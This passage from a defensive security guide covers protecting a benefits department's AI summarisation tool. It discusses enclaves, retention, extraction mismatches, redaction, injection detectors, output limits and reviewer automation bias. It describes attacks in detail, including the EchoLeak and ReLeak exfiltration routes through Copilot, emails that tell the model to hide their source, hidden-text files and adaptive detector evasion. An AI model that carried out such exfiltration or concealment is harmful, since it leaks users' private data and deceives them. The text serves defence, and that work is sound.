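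Dragos thinks running models in-house makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. A file of medical reports and home addresses probably counts as that sensitive.

### Checking the promise with hardware

A department that uses an outside supplier can ask for technical evidence in addition to a contract. A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer in which the processor encrypts the program's memory, so that the supplier's staff and the rest of the machine's software cannot read it. Remote attestation lets the customer check what is running inside. In the benefits tool, it would work like this:

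1. The supplier's server loads the model software into the enclave, and the processor calculates a fingerprint of that software. Changing even one character of the program would change the fingerprint.
2. The enclave creates an encryption key. The processor signs the fingerprint and the public half of that key, using a secret that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The dispatcher verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the department has approved.
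4. If both checks pass, the dispatcher encrypts the case file so that only the enclave can open it. If either fails, it sends nothing.

Apple uses the same principle. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* explains that an Apple device confirms a server is running only approved software before sending it any data. Graphics chips do most of a large model's calculations, so they need similar protection. Apple's system on Google Cloud therefore uses NVIDIA's confidential-computing features as well as Intel's.

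A fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that the software deletes anything. A reviewer still has to read the code and confirm that it writes no prompts to disk, sends none to a logging service and clears its memory between requests. Attestation then shows that the supplier is running the version the reviewer approved. Without access to the code, the department would know only that the supplier had not changed the software.

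The approved software can also contain flaws. On 8 November 2026, an intruder exploited a fault in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI uses to run its models. The fault let the intruder run code inside one server, where they could have watched requests, including those in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the enclave. It fixed the fault on all its servers and found no sign that the intruder had reached stored private conversations.

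Enclaves are also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeated enclaves on Intel or AMD processors using inexpensive equipment attached to the server's memory. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secrets that the processors use for attestation. With such a secret, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave, and the dispatcher would send it the case file.

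Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand someone who can physically tamper with the machine. This leaves a gap for customers who bought enclaves so that they would not have to trust the hosting company. A dishonest technician might be able to attach equipment to a server, which a thief working over the internet cannot do. The department therefore still has to ask who can enter the data centre, who can open the machines and how the supplier would detect tampering.

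Enclaves are worth having if the files must go to a supplier, because they let the dispatcher check part of the supplier's promise on every request. They are less useful on the department's own servers, where they would mostly exclude the department's own administrators.

### Keeping records without keeping everything

Deleting every trace would also cause problems. A claimant who waited too long may ask why, and a court or auditor may want to see what the tool produced. Britain's Public Records Act makes departments responsible for selecting and safeguarding records that deserve permanent preservation, and the US Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions. British data protection law, however, forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

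Security staff also need evidence, and David C's article for the NCSC recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full inputs and outputs. If staff discover in March that one landlord's letters have been changing urgency labels since January, they need logs from those months to find the affected claimants. But a log of every prompt would recreate the store of case files that stateless processing is meant to prevent.

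The department can reconcile these duties by separating three kinds of record.

The summary and the label belong in the case system. If a caseworker relied on a summary, it is part of the claim's history, so the department should keep it for as long as the rest of the file. If an official changed the label, the department should also keep the original.

The ordinary activity log, which contains no text from the file, should also record the versions of the model and system prompt and a fingerprint of the text the model read. Staff can keep this log for a year or more at little risk. An investigator can use the fingerprint to check whether a document has changed since the model read it.

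The department should keep full prompts and raw answers in a separate, encrypted log on its own systems, so that the supplier's zero-retention terms stay in place. The dispatcher can add entries but cannot read or alter them. Two named officials must approve any search, and the log records who searched and why. Each entry has a fixed deletion date, which software enforces.

Deleting files from the log after 30 days would limit it to about 4,100 files, but the thefts that Dragos found had gone unnoticed for months, so a 30-day log would have lost the earliest evidence. Keeping files for 90 days would raise the total to about 12,300 but give investigators a better chance of finding early evidence. Ninety days seems a reasonable starting point for the benefits tool, provided that the department can protect the log at least as well as the case system.

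The department could reduce the exposure by storing only the raw answer and taking the input from the case file when it needs to investigate. This works if the case system preserves the original documents and someone keeps the old version of the parser, which may have extracted hidden text that a caseworker would not see. The department still has to store the raw answer because running the model again may give a different one.

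Officials will sometimes need to keep an entry longer, for example when a claimant appeals. They should copy that entry into the appeal file and let the rest of the log expire on schedule. The log's backups need the same deletion date, since they would otherwise keep the text for weeks or months longer.

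## Checking what goes in

Even with isolation, split designs and deletion rules, the model still reads whatever a claimant, landlord or former partner has put in the file. Input checks let the department examine or change that material before the model reads it. In the benefits tool, the steps that open files submitted by outsiders should run in the parser's microVM, because a hostile file can attack the checking software too.

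### Accepting and rebuilding files

The department should decide which file types it needs, such as PDFs, photographs and Word documents, and refuse everything else. The software should identify the type from the file's contents, since anyone can change the name. It should also refuse password-protected files and archives such as ZIP files. A claimant who sends an unsupported file still needs an answer, so the file should go to a caseworker.

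The file type also affects how much the model's input text can differ from what a person sees. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) explains that plain text allows little difference because the stored characters are the ones on the screen. Web pages and emails add styling that can hide or move text. Office files allow the most difference because they spread content across linked parts and store values separately from how they appear. Where the department has a choice, it should ask claimants to type answers into an online form instead of uploading a Word document.

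The next step is to rebuild each accepted file. Software copies the text and pictures into a new file without the macros, scripts, embedded programs and links to outside content. Anything not on a list of permitted content is left out, so the software doesn't have to recognise an attack. On 10 March 2026, Microsoft fixed an Excel flaw that let code hidden in a workbook run without anyone clicking on it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), warned that AI tools such as Copilot increased the risk. A rebuild that kept only the workbook's values should have discarded such code.

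Rebuilding a document doesn't remove an instruction written as an ordinary sentence. It may also keep hidden text unless the software checks for it.

### Comparing the text with the page

A caseworker sees what Word or a PDF viewer displays, but the model usually receives text that a different program has extracted from the file. Li tested ten widely used extraction programs on Office files, and the output of every one differed from the display. Across the ten, Li found 19 places where a program could extract text that a reader can't see and 12 where it could omit visible text. In one example, Excel displays a budget total of $1,000, but the file stores 1,000,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the larger number.

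Li then built files to exploit these differences and gave them to four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. The files misled the products in 64% of 400 trials, and no product resisted all five types of file. None of the files contained instructions for the model, so a detector for planted instructions would have had nothing to find.

The same differences cause accidents. In a sample of real Office files, many from government websites, Li found hidden text in 7% of Word documents, which makes it too common to treat as a sign of fraud. Li also found footers in 56%, and several extractors drop them. This matters little if the footer of a landlord's letter contains only a reference number, but if it contains the eviction date, the summary may omit it.

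PDFs have similar problems. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from what appears on the page. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested was exposed to between 12 and 21 of them. Filters for hidden text stopped only some, because others hide nothing and instead make the file give the extractor a different word from the one on the page.

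The best remedy is to turn every page into an image and read the text from that. Google's Gemini web chat resisted all 25 techniques in documents of up to 80 pages, but 21 of the techniques worked at 120 pages, apparently because the service had switched to text extraction without notifying the user. Some benefit files run to hundreds of pages, so the department should test its own system with a long one.

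Li's own defence, Prism, is faster for Office files. It uses the file's formatting rules to work out what Word or Excel would display, and renders an image only where the rules don't determine the result, as with the order of text boxes on a slide. Applying the rules takes about half a millisecond per document, and rendering takes about 12 seconds. Prism corrected every attack in Li's tests and, when used only as a checker, flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents. At 200 files a day and ten documents a file, the benefits tool would need less than seven hours of computing a day even if it rendered every document.

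Reading text from images introduces errors, especially with handwriting, and a misread digit can change a rent figure. Li also leaves open whether Prism's image step can handle text too small for a person to see. The benefits tool should give the model the text read from the page and compare that text with the extracted text. If a date or an amount differs, or a whole paragraph appears in only one version, a caseworker should read the file instead. The comparison can't detect a false statement printed plainly on the page.

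### Leaving out what the task does not need

The summary and the urgency label don't depend on the claimant's bank account number, National Insurance number or telephone number. These are separate fields on the claim form, so ordinary code can leave them out of the model's input. Because the model can't leak a number it never received, this is the most reliable privacy measure in the sequence.

The same number may also appear in a letter or bank statement, so the department can search the rest of the file for the values it removed from the form. The redaction toolkit in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) includes such a search, although Burkin's test data had no forms to supply the values.

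Staff can mark files that should never reach the model, such as those of claimants in hiding, but this works only if the dispatcher checks for the mark before copying a file.

Input checks can fail, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026. Administrators can set a rule to keep emails and documents labelled confidential away from Copilot. On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails anyway. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in its advisory of 3 February (CW1226324). The fault let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

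The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England. GMX reported that the NHS told BBC News the fault had not exposed patient information.

Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). But the rule restricted what the AI could process, even in emails the user was allowed to read. An organisation may have good reason to keep an AI tool away from an email that its author can open, for example because a summary is easy to paste somewhere less secure. A label works only where code enforces it, and the code didn't enforce it in those two folders.

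This kind of fault is easy to test for. After the fix, the writer at Office 365 IT Pros sent a labelled email about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. Copilot found the email but withheld its contents. A department can put a fake record with the right marking in each folder and document store, then repeat the test after each update. The benefits tool's dispatcher should also stop if a file's marking is missing or unreadable.

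Microsoft (2026) is preparing another exclusion rule for Copilot, which will let administrators keep out emails from external or untrusted domains. It has delayed the start of the worldwide release from July 2026 to late January 2027. The rule could stop attacks like EchoLeak, which began with an outsider's email. The benefits tool can't use a similar rule because outsiders write most of what it has to summarise.

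### Replacing names and numbers

The remaining letters and reports still contain names, addresses and case numbers. Redaction software can replace each with a placeholder, such as "Person 2". Each placeholder has to stay the same throughout the file, or the model can't tell whether the landlord in one letter is also the man making threats in another. A small program can keep the table that links placeholders to names, put the names back into the finished summary and then delete the table. It should leave addresses out of the summary, since the caseworker can look them up.

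Redaction limits what a supplier, or someone who breaks into the supplier's systems, can learn from a prompt. It does little against a planted instruction to change the label. If redaction has low recall, the share of identifiers it finds, private details stay in the text. If it has low precision, the share of its removals that were identifiers, it also removes things the model needs.

California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without seeing names, race or skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested the redaction system they had built for this, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a sample of police reports, 3.3% of the redacted narratives still contained something the law requires prosecutors to remove, or 6.7% when locations were also counted. At those rates, between 1,650 and 3,350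 of the benefits department's files would keep at least one such detail each year.

Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of reports. Staff may be overlooking most of what the software misses, although Walia and colleagues consider many of these misses borderline.

Results on medical text vary widely:

| Test | Records | Share of identifiers found |
|---|---|---|
| Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* | 100 notes from a Texas children's hospital | 76% and 80% for two purpose-built tools; 96% for the language model with the best overall score |
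| Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* | 3,650 NHS records | 95.0% for the best tool; 98.6% for clinicians |
| Burkin | Nursing notes | 98.9% for his most thorough setting |
| Burkin | Hospital discharge summaries | 95.3% for the same setting |

One of the two purpose-built tools in Palacios and colleagues' test, Stanford's TiDE, normally receives a list of the patient's known details, which it lacked here. Many of the identifiers that the language models missed were local, such as an abbreviation for the hospital or the name of a building. When the prompt listed these categories, one model's count of such misses fell from 61 to 13. The people who prepared the answer key also missed some identifiers. An expert reviewed 49 removals that were marked as mistakes under the key and found that all were real identifiers.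 A benefits department should therefore give the software its own office names, abbreviations and reference formats, and should not assume that its human checkers find everything.

Asking a model to check its own work can make the results worse. In Burkin's development tests, a second pass by the same model lowered the share of identifiers found by about a quarter. His toolkit has a more useful safeguard, which is to return nothing instead of a partly redacted note if any of its detectors fails.

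A high success rate per identifier can still leave many files with a leak. If software finds each identifier with probability r and a file contains n of them, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − rⁿ.

With r = 0.99 and n = 50, that is about 40%. The formula assumes that misses are independent, but they cluster, because software that misses an unusual surname once may miss it throughout the file. The true share of affected files is therefore probably lower.

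Medical redaction tools also usually remove dates, which the benefits tool needs. If a placeholder replaces the date, the model can't identify an eviction on Friday as urgent, so the department has to leave such dates in. It should also check separately how well a tool finds names and places, because dates made up 72% of the identifiers in Palacios and colleagues' notes and so dominate the overall score.

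### People without names

Removing every name from a file may not hide who it is about. A letter about a bus driver with triplets and a rare blood disorder may identify the family to anyone in the same town. These indirect clues are harder for software to recognise. *Morpheus* (2026), a test on Greek medical notes, reports that its software removed 98.5% of direct identifiers but only 93.4% of indirect ones.

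How much this matters depends on what the reader already knows. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital records from Washington State that contained no names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. Success was much rarer in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), in which testers tried to identify people from anonymised web searches. They targeted 98,501 people and proposed 1,972 matches. Alphabet, Google's parent company, confirmed that 93 were at least partly right. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites research that found a low risk of language models identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court decisions.

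A former partner who sees a single redacted prompt could recognise the claimant at once from the children's ages, the illness and the old address. A thief with 4,000 stolen prompts and no particular target might identify few claimants, but the department should still treat redacted files as confidential and keep the same access limits on them.

### Marking untrusted text as data

Once the text is ready, the system prompt can tell the model that everything between two markers comes from outsiders and is material to summarise. The software should generate a new random marker for each file, so that a letter writer can't include a matching one to fake the end of the marked section. David C notes that Microsoft found marking made injection harder, and that even simple tags around outside text can help.

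The benefits tool should use marking because it adds almost no overhead. But no code forces the model to follow the marks, whereas the split designs use ordinary code to limit what a fooled model can cause. Marking also doesn't protect against a false eviction date, because the model should treat the date as data anyway.

### Detecting planted instructions

The simplest detector is a blocklist, which searches for forbidden phrases. It fails because an attacker can always reword the attack, as David C warned. A planted instruction might be written as a polite note about office procedure or in another language, and the model could still act on it. A blocklist also flags innocent text, such as a claimant's letter that says "please ignore my previous letter".

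Most current detectors use a trained model instead. Developers train it on examples of harmless and hostile text so that it can score new text, and the software raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The model can recognise some rewordings that a list would miss, but attackers can search for wording that scores as harmless. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the adaptive attacks that Narisetty and colleagues cite. The attacks targeted twelve defences, including marking and detectors, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

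Newer detectors do better in some controlled tests. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) describes a detector that combines a PDF's text with information about how the file places and draws it, which ordinary extraction discards. On 2,919 test documents, it scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. An older detector that used only the extracted text missed many of the attacks. The researchers generated all the documents themselves and don't claim the result would hold for real ones. A simpler detector got a perfect score on the same test, but further checks showed it relied on accidental clues in how the researchers had made the files.

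Retraining a detector on a new attack can also work, but it can cause many more false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), retraining cut the share of compromised runs from 91.5% to zero for one type of web agent, but raised false alarms from 1.1% to 38.9%. With another type of agent, false alarms rose to 76.7%. The harmless pages had pop-up notices much like those used in the attacks, so ordinary pages might cause fewer false alarms. The drop to zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the detector had trained on the researchers' own attack pages.

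*BrowseSafe++* (2026) goes beyond a fixed set of attacks by having one model review each failed attack and another revise it. An outsider gets less feedback from the benefits tool because they don't see the summary, but a claimant may notice that a second letter got a faster reply than the first.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 20 of the department's 50,000 files a year contain a planted instruction, and a detector catches 95% of those files and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

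| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile files | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless files | about 500 | about 49,480 | 49,980 |

Only 19 of about 519 alarms are real, which is under 4%. The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of files that are hostile, s is the share of hostile files that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless files that it flags. When p is tiny, f largely determines the result. This is also why laboratory scores can mislead. A third of the files in *CrackedPDFs* were hostile, compared with one in 2,500 here.

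The department would get about two alarms per working day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 130 hours a year, which it could probably manage. With a false alarm rate of 38.9%, it would get nearly 80 a day and need almost three full-time reviewers.

The department also has to know whether the 1% false alarm rate applies to documents or to whole files. If the detector checks ten documents in each file separately and wrongly flags 1% of documents, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless files, or about 4,800 a year. A department can avoid building its own detector by using a shared service, such as the guardrails for Singapore's public agencies described in GovTech Singapore's *Features & Roadmap* (2025), but it still has to measure the false alarm rate on its own files.

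Even with only two alarms a day, a reviewer who finds a real attack about once every 13 working days may start dismissing alarms without reading the files. Managers can add test files containing known attacks to the queue to check whether reviewers still catch them, and can show reviewers the exact passage that caused each alarm.

The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a lower threshold caught 99% of hostile files but flagged 5% of harmless ones, the department would catch about one more attack a year and get 2,000 more false alarms. A higher threshold might catch 70% of hostile files and flag 0.1% of harmless ones. The department would then get 14 real alarms and about 50 false ones a year, but would miss six attacks.

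If an alarm only means that a caseworker reads the file without an AI summary, a false alarm adds some reading time, and a fairly low threshold makes sense. If an alarm starts a fraud inquiry or delays a payment, the same threshold would harm hundreds of honest claimants. The benefits department should send flagged files to a caseworker without an AI summary and keep each case in its normal place in the queue. It should not treat the alarm itself as evidence against the claimant, who may not have written the suspicious letter.

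The 20 hostile files are an assumption, and the department won't know the true number. If it were 200, more than a quarter of the alarms would be real. The 95% detection rate is also uncertain, because it was measured on attacks that had already been collected, and someone who tests a letter against the same detector before sending it can evade detection more often. The department should record how many alarms prove real and adjust the threshold, but this record won't include the attacks the detector missed.

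## Checking what comes out

A letter that gets past the input checks can still influence the model's answer, and that answer has to leave the sandbox. The department can restrict the answer to a set format and have ordinary code reject anything else before it reaches a caseworker or the queue. A narrower format limits the harm a misled model can do, but it suits fewer tasks.

### Output controls from strict to loose

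A system can combine several of these controls.

| Control | What it prevents | What can still get through | Tasks that can live with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label from a fixed list | Text of any kind, including links and copied details | A wrong label | Sorting letters, ordering a queue |
| Typed form with length limits | Sentences, links, values of the wrong kind | A false date or amount | Extracting deadlines, rents and yes-or-no facts |
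| Quotations checked against the file | Invented wording | A misleading selection, or a lie that a letter really contains | Finding passages for an official to read or redact |
| Free text without links, images or active formatting | Requests to outside servers when the text appears on screen | Private details, false statements | Summaries for someone who may read the whole file |
| Free text after a scan for identifiers | Known numbers and addresses copied by accident | Disguised or indirect details, false statements | Notes that go to a wider group of staff |
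| Free text after human review | Whatever the reviewer notices | Whatever the reviewer misses | Letters to claimants |

A small program, separate from the dispatcher, can check that the answer is one of the four permitted labels. Some model servers also restrict the model's output to tokens that fit those labels. If the answer still doesn't match, the system should treat it like any other failed step.

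Each field in a typed form needs a range of allowed values. A deadline might have to be a date in the next year, and a weekly rent a whole number of pounds below 2,000. A length limit alone protects much less, because 20 characters can hold a National Insurance number, a house number and a postcode.

For checked quotations, the model names a document and copies a passage from it, and the program looks for exactly that passage in the text the model read. This suits the FCDO Services task of marking sensitive passages, because the output only marks places in an existing document. It constrains a summary less, because the model could quote the landlord's sentence that the arrears are settled and leave out the court notice on the next page. The screen should at least show who wrote each quoted sentence.

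Filters that search free text for dangerous formatting tend to miss some variants, so the benefits tool's plain-text display is safer. The checking program should also reject invisible characters. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A clickable link carried inbox data that the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer making links clickable.

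A scan for identifiers works best when it searches for real values. The checking program can take the claimant's address, telephone number and bank details from the claim form and search the summary for them. This catches a model that copies an address by accident, but a planted instruction could make the model write the address in a form the scan doesn't recognise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues classify filters on a model's responses as heuristics, which make attacks harder but aren't guaranteed to stop them. According to GovTech Singapore, Singapore's shared service for public agencies applies such filters to both inputs and outputs.

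All these checks have to finish before anyone sees the answer. Many assistants display each word as the model produces it, so text may appear before the checks have finished. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that combined three weaknesses. One was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* locates that fault in the software that cleans up Copilot's answers, and reports that one click could have exposed emails, calendar data and files. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the vulnerability critical and says that Microsoft has fully mitigated it and that nobody had exploited it. The benefits tool doesn't need to show unfinished summaries, so it can hold each one until every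 check has passed.

### How much a label can give away

For the strictest formats, engineers can limit a leak by counting the possible answers. As with the small answers that FIDES allows, one of four labels carries at most two bits. A secret with N equally likely values needs log₂ N bits. A nine-digit identifier has a billion possible values and needs about 30. The number of labels k, each with n options, that could carry it is therefore

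k ≥ log₂ N / log₂ n ≈ 29.9 / 2 ≈ 15.

In principle, 15 labels are enough, since 4¹⁵ is slightly more than a billion.

An attacker would have to influence and see all 15 labels. The benefits tool reads one file per call and a label can reveal only what that file contains, so each label would have to come from a call that read a file containing the identifier. A former partner would need the department to process the claimant's file 15 times, and some way to learn the label each time. The department can rule this out by limiting reruns. If it labels each file at most three times, the labels carry at most six bits, which would give an attacker at best 64 chances in a billion of guessing the identifier at the first attempt.

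The count has to include every outcome an outsider could notice. If a failed run has its own visible effect, such as a letter telling the claimant to expect a delay, there are five outcomes instead of four, and 13 runs could carry the identifier.

Leaking even a few bits can still do serious harm when the attacker already knows a lot. If the former partner has narrowed the claimant's new home to four towns, a single label could reveal which one it is.

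Forms with fixed field types can carry more information than they appear to. A form with a four-level urgency label, a yes-or-no answer about eviction, two dates in the next year and a weekly rent in whole pounds below £2,000 has about 2.1 billion possible combinations, or 31 bits. One completed form could therefore carry a nine-digit identifier while every field looked ordinary. Checking values against the file reduces this capacity. If the file mentions only ten dates and five amounts, and the program rejects all others, about 4,000 combinations remain, or 12 bits.

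The department cannot usefully bound how much information a one-page summary could carry. A page of 3,000 characters, drawn freely from letters, digits and spaces, could carry more than 15,000 bits, enough for 500 such identifiers. Readable sentences carry much less, but nobody can say how much less when a misled model has written them. The department therefore has to rely on limiting who receives the summary.

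### EchoLeak: several checks that failed together

Copilot's answers are free text with formatting, and in 2025 the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) showed how such an answer could leak private data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of the Aim Security team that discovered it. Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, files and Teams messages.

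Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the leak through several safeguards:

- Microsoft's detector for planted instructions passed the attacker's email, which read like a normal business request to its human recipient.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers recognised only some of the ways to write one.
- The browser's allow-list for images included a Microsoft service that would contact other sites.
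- The planted text told Copilot not to mention the email, so the user had no clue to where the answer came from. A theft would have looked like a broken image.

The detector's mistake did not have to cause a leak. If the answer had contained no links or images, the data could not have been sent out automatically, no matter how thoroughly the email had misled the model.

Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May and published a notice on 11 June. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the official record, gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said in its notice that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack and that customers did not need to do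 anything. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

Outsiders can do little to confirm that, but there is no evidence against it. Ravia's other finding matters more to a department buying such a product. As far as the discoverers knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, so customers depended entirely on Microsoft for about four months without knowing it.

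### The same weakness in December 2026

Aim Security has since become part of Cato Networks, whose researchers published three more attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that the user didn't have to open, and Microsoft's detector again failed to stop the planted instructions.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* describes three ways Copilot could leak private data. Copilot could put private information into the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service would pass that information to an outside server. It could also save a file with private data in a link. Microsoft's background software later followed the link, sometimes after the chat had ended. Copilot's code interpreter could also send data out directly, although Microsoft stated in its documentation that the interpreter's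 sandbox blocked outbound traffic.

Microsoft has patched all three flaws. Cato reported them between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). The image flaw therefore stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Cato knows of no affected customers.

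Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but Microsoft's patches confirm the flaws existed. Flaws of this kind have persisted, and they have spread as Copilot has gained new abilities. Cleaning up the text in the chat window would not have closed the route through saved files, so a department has to apply its output rules to every file an assistant creates. The benefits tool avoids all three routes because it shows no images, creates no documents and runs no model-written code.

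### An answer can be well formed and false

Suppose a claimant's file contains a court notice of eviction in six days and a long letter from the landlord. The letter says that everyone has been reasonable and that tenants in this position always find somewhere to go. It contains no instructions or false dates. The model reads the whole file, writes a fluent summary and labels the case routine. The claimant may lose their home as a result, even though the label is on the permitted list, reveals almost nothing, reaches the right team and passes every format check.

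*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this judgement manipulation. It argues that an agent is secure only if its actions carry out what the user intended, from the request to the final effect. That requires trustworthy tools, instructions that come only from the user, data that stays within permitted routes, and judgements that hostile material can't distort. In the paper's example, a model that reviews scientific papers gives one a better score because it describes itself as the finest in its field.

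They state the condition on judgement as an equation:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the model has to read, and J(q, d) is the model's decision. The symbol δ stands for added content that shouldn't affect the correct answer, and ⊕ means adding it to the material. In the benefits example, δ is the landlord's soothing prose. The correct label is "urgent" with or without that prose, so a model that changes its label when the prose is added violates the condition.

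Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL, which tracks where each value comes from, as fully protecting instructions and data flows. They rate it as not protecting judgement, because its rules govern what the system does with tools, not what the model concludes from a document. They give detectors partial credit, since a detector may remove an explicit instruction that would have skewed the decision. The landlord's letter contains no such instruction to remove. The ratings are based on an analysis of how each defence works, so they show that a gap exists but not how often attackers could use it.

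The condition is also hard to check, because someone has to know the correct answer before they can say which content should have made no difference. It does not cover a plausible lie about the facts either. If the landlord falsely wrote that he had withdrawn the eviction, a careful official reading only the file might also call the case routine. Someone would have to ring the claimant or the court to find out.

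Ordinary code can still catch some wrong labels by comparing one answer with another. If a typed form lists an eviction within 14 days but the label is "routine", the code can send the case to an official. This works best when a separate model call has read the court notice.

The department could also approximate the equation by running each file again with one outsider's letter left out. If the label becomes more urgent without the landlord's letter, an official should read that letter. With ten documents in a typical file, this would take up to 500,000 extra calls a year. It would also flag honest letters that report good news, such as a landlord agreeing to wait for the rent.

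### Whether reviewers catch the errors

An official can recognise that an eviction in six days isn't routine, but only by looking at the court notice. Someone who spends a minute confirming each label will mostly compare it with the summary, and the same letter may have distorted both. If reading each file takes 20 minutes, 200 files a day would need about 67 hours of work, or roughly nine full-time staff, so the tool would save very little.

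Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, but they give no figures. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a study by Dratsch and colleagues, gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. In it, 27 radiologists assigned breast scans to standard categories after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

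That task is much like confirming an urgency label, because the reviewer sees a proposed category and decides whether to accept it. It is less like checking a summary, where the error may be a missing sentence that nothing on the page points to. The percentages won't apply to benefits staff, but they are a reason to doubt that a confirmation step catches most errors.

The 9% withdrawal rate in the Home Office's asylum pilots shows that people whose job is checking do find faults, but not how many faulty summaries they passed. To measure that, a department would have to plant known errors in some summaries and count how many its reviewers caught. The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong dates, since omissions are probably harder to spot.

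Reading a random sample in full takes less work, but it mainly measures the error rate. If 100 urgent cases a year received a routine label, a 5% sample would contain about five of them and miss the other 95 or so. The department can protect more people by choosing which files to read. An ordinary program could pick out every file that contains a court notice or a hospital letter but has a low urgency label, and an official could read those in full.

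For the selected files, the official should choose a label before the screen reveals the model's choice. An official who has judged a case urgent then already has a reason to question the label "routine", rather than having to find one after seeing it. For the summary, the screen can show each date and amount beside the page it came from, so that false figures are quick to check. The caseworker still needs the original documents to find facts the summary left out.

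### What research data centres do differently

Secure research data centres have long treated output checking as a job that requires training. National statistics offices and other bodies run these centres so that approved researchers can analyse confidential records without taking them away. Researchers work inside a closed system, and results leave only after staff have vetted them.

Staff vet the results for disclosure. In a table of counts, they commonly question or refuse any figure that represents fewer than a set number of people, often ten. They also compare results with earlier releases. If one table gives the total payments to 30 claimants in a town and another gives the total for the 29 who are under 80, subtracting one total from the other reveals exactly what the oldest claimant receives, even though both groups are large enough to pass the first check. As with the 15 labels,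 answers that are harmless separately reveal a secret together.

Some of this practice would also work in the benefits department. The people who vet results are separate from those who want them released, and they can refuse. Researchers usually have to explain their tables and supply the underlying counts so that a checker doesn't have to reconstruct the analysis. Similarly, the benefits tool can make checking easier by giving a page reference for every fact in a summary.

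The main test would not work for the summaries, because each is about one identifiable person and would fail any minimum count. A disclosure check would also miss the false "routine" label, because a wrong label, like a research table with an arithmetic mistake, can be safe to release if it identifies nobody. Researchers can usually wait for the centres to check their results, but some benefits cases can't wait a day. The centres' rules fit better when the department publishes statistics drawn from the tool's labels, such as the number of urgent cases in each district, because it can apply the minimum counts and the comparison with earlier tables directly.

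## Testing the controls and estimating the risk that remains

A court notice missing from one summary, or an address that gets past the output scan, shows that a control can fail. Before approving the tool, the department also needs to know roughly how often the whole system would fail and how much harm a failure would do. It can learn part of this through red teaming, which means having people attack the system before real attackers do.

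### A test programme for the benefits tool

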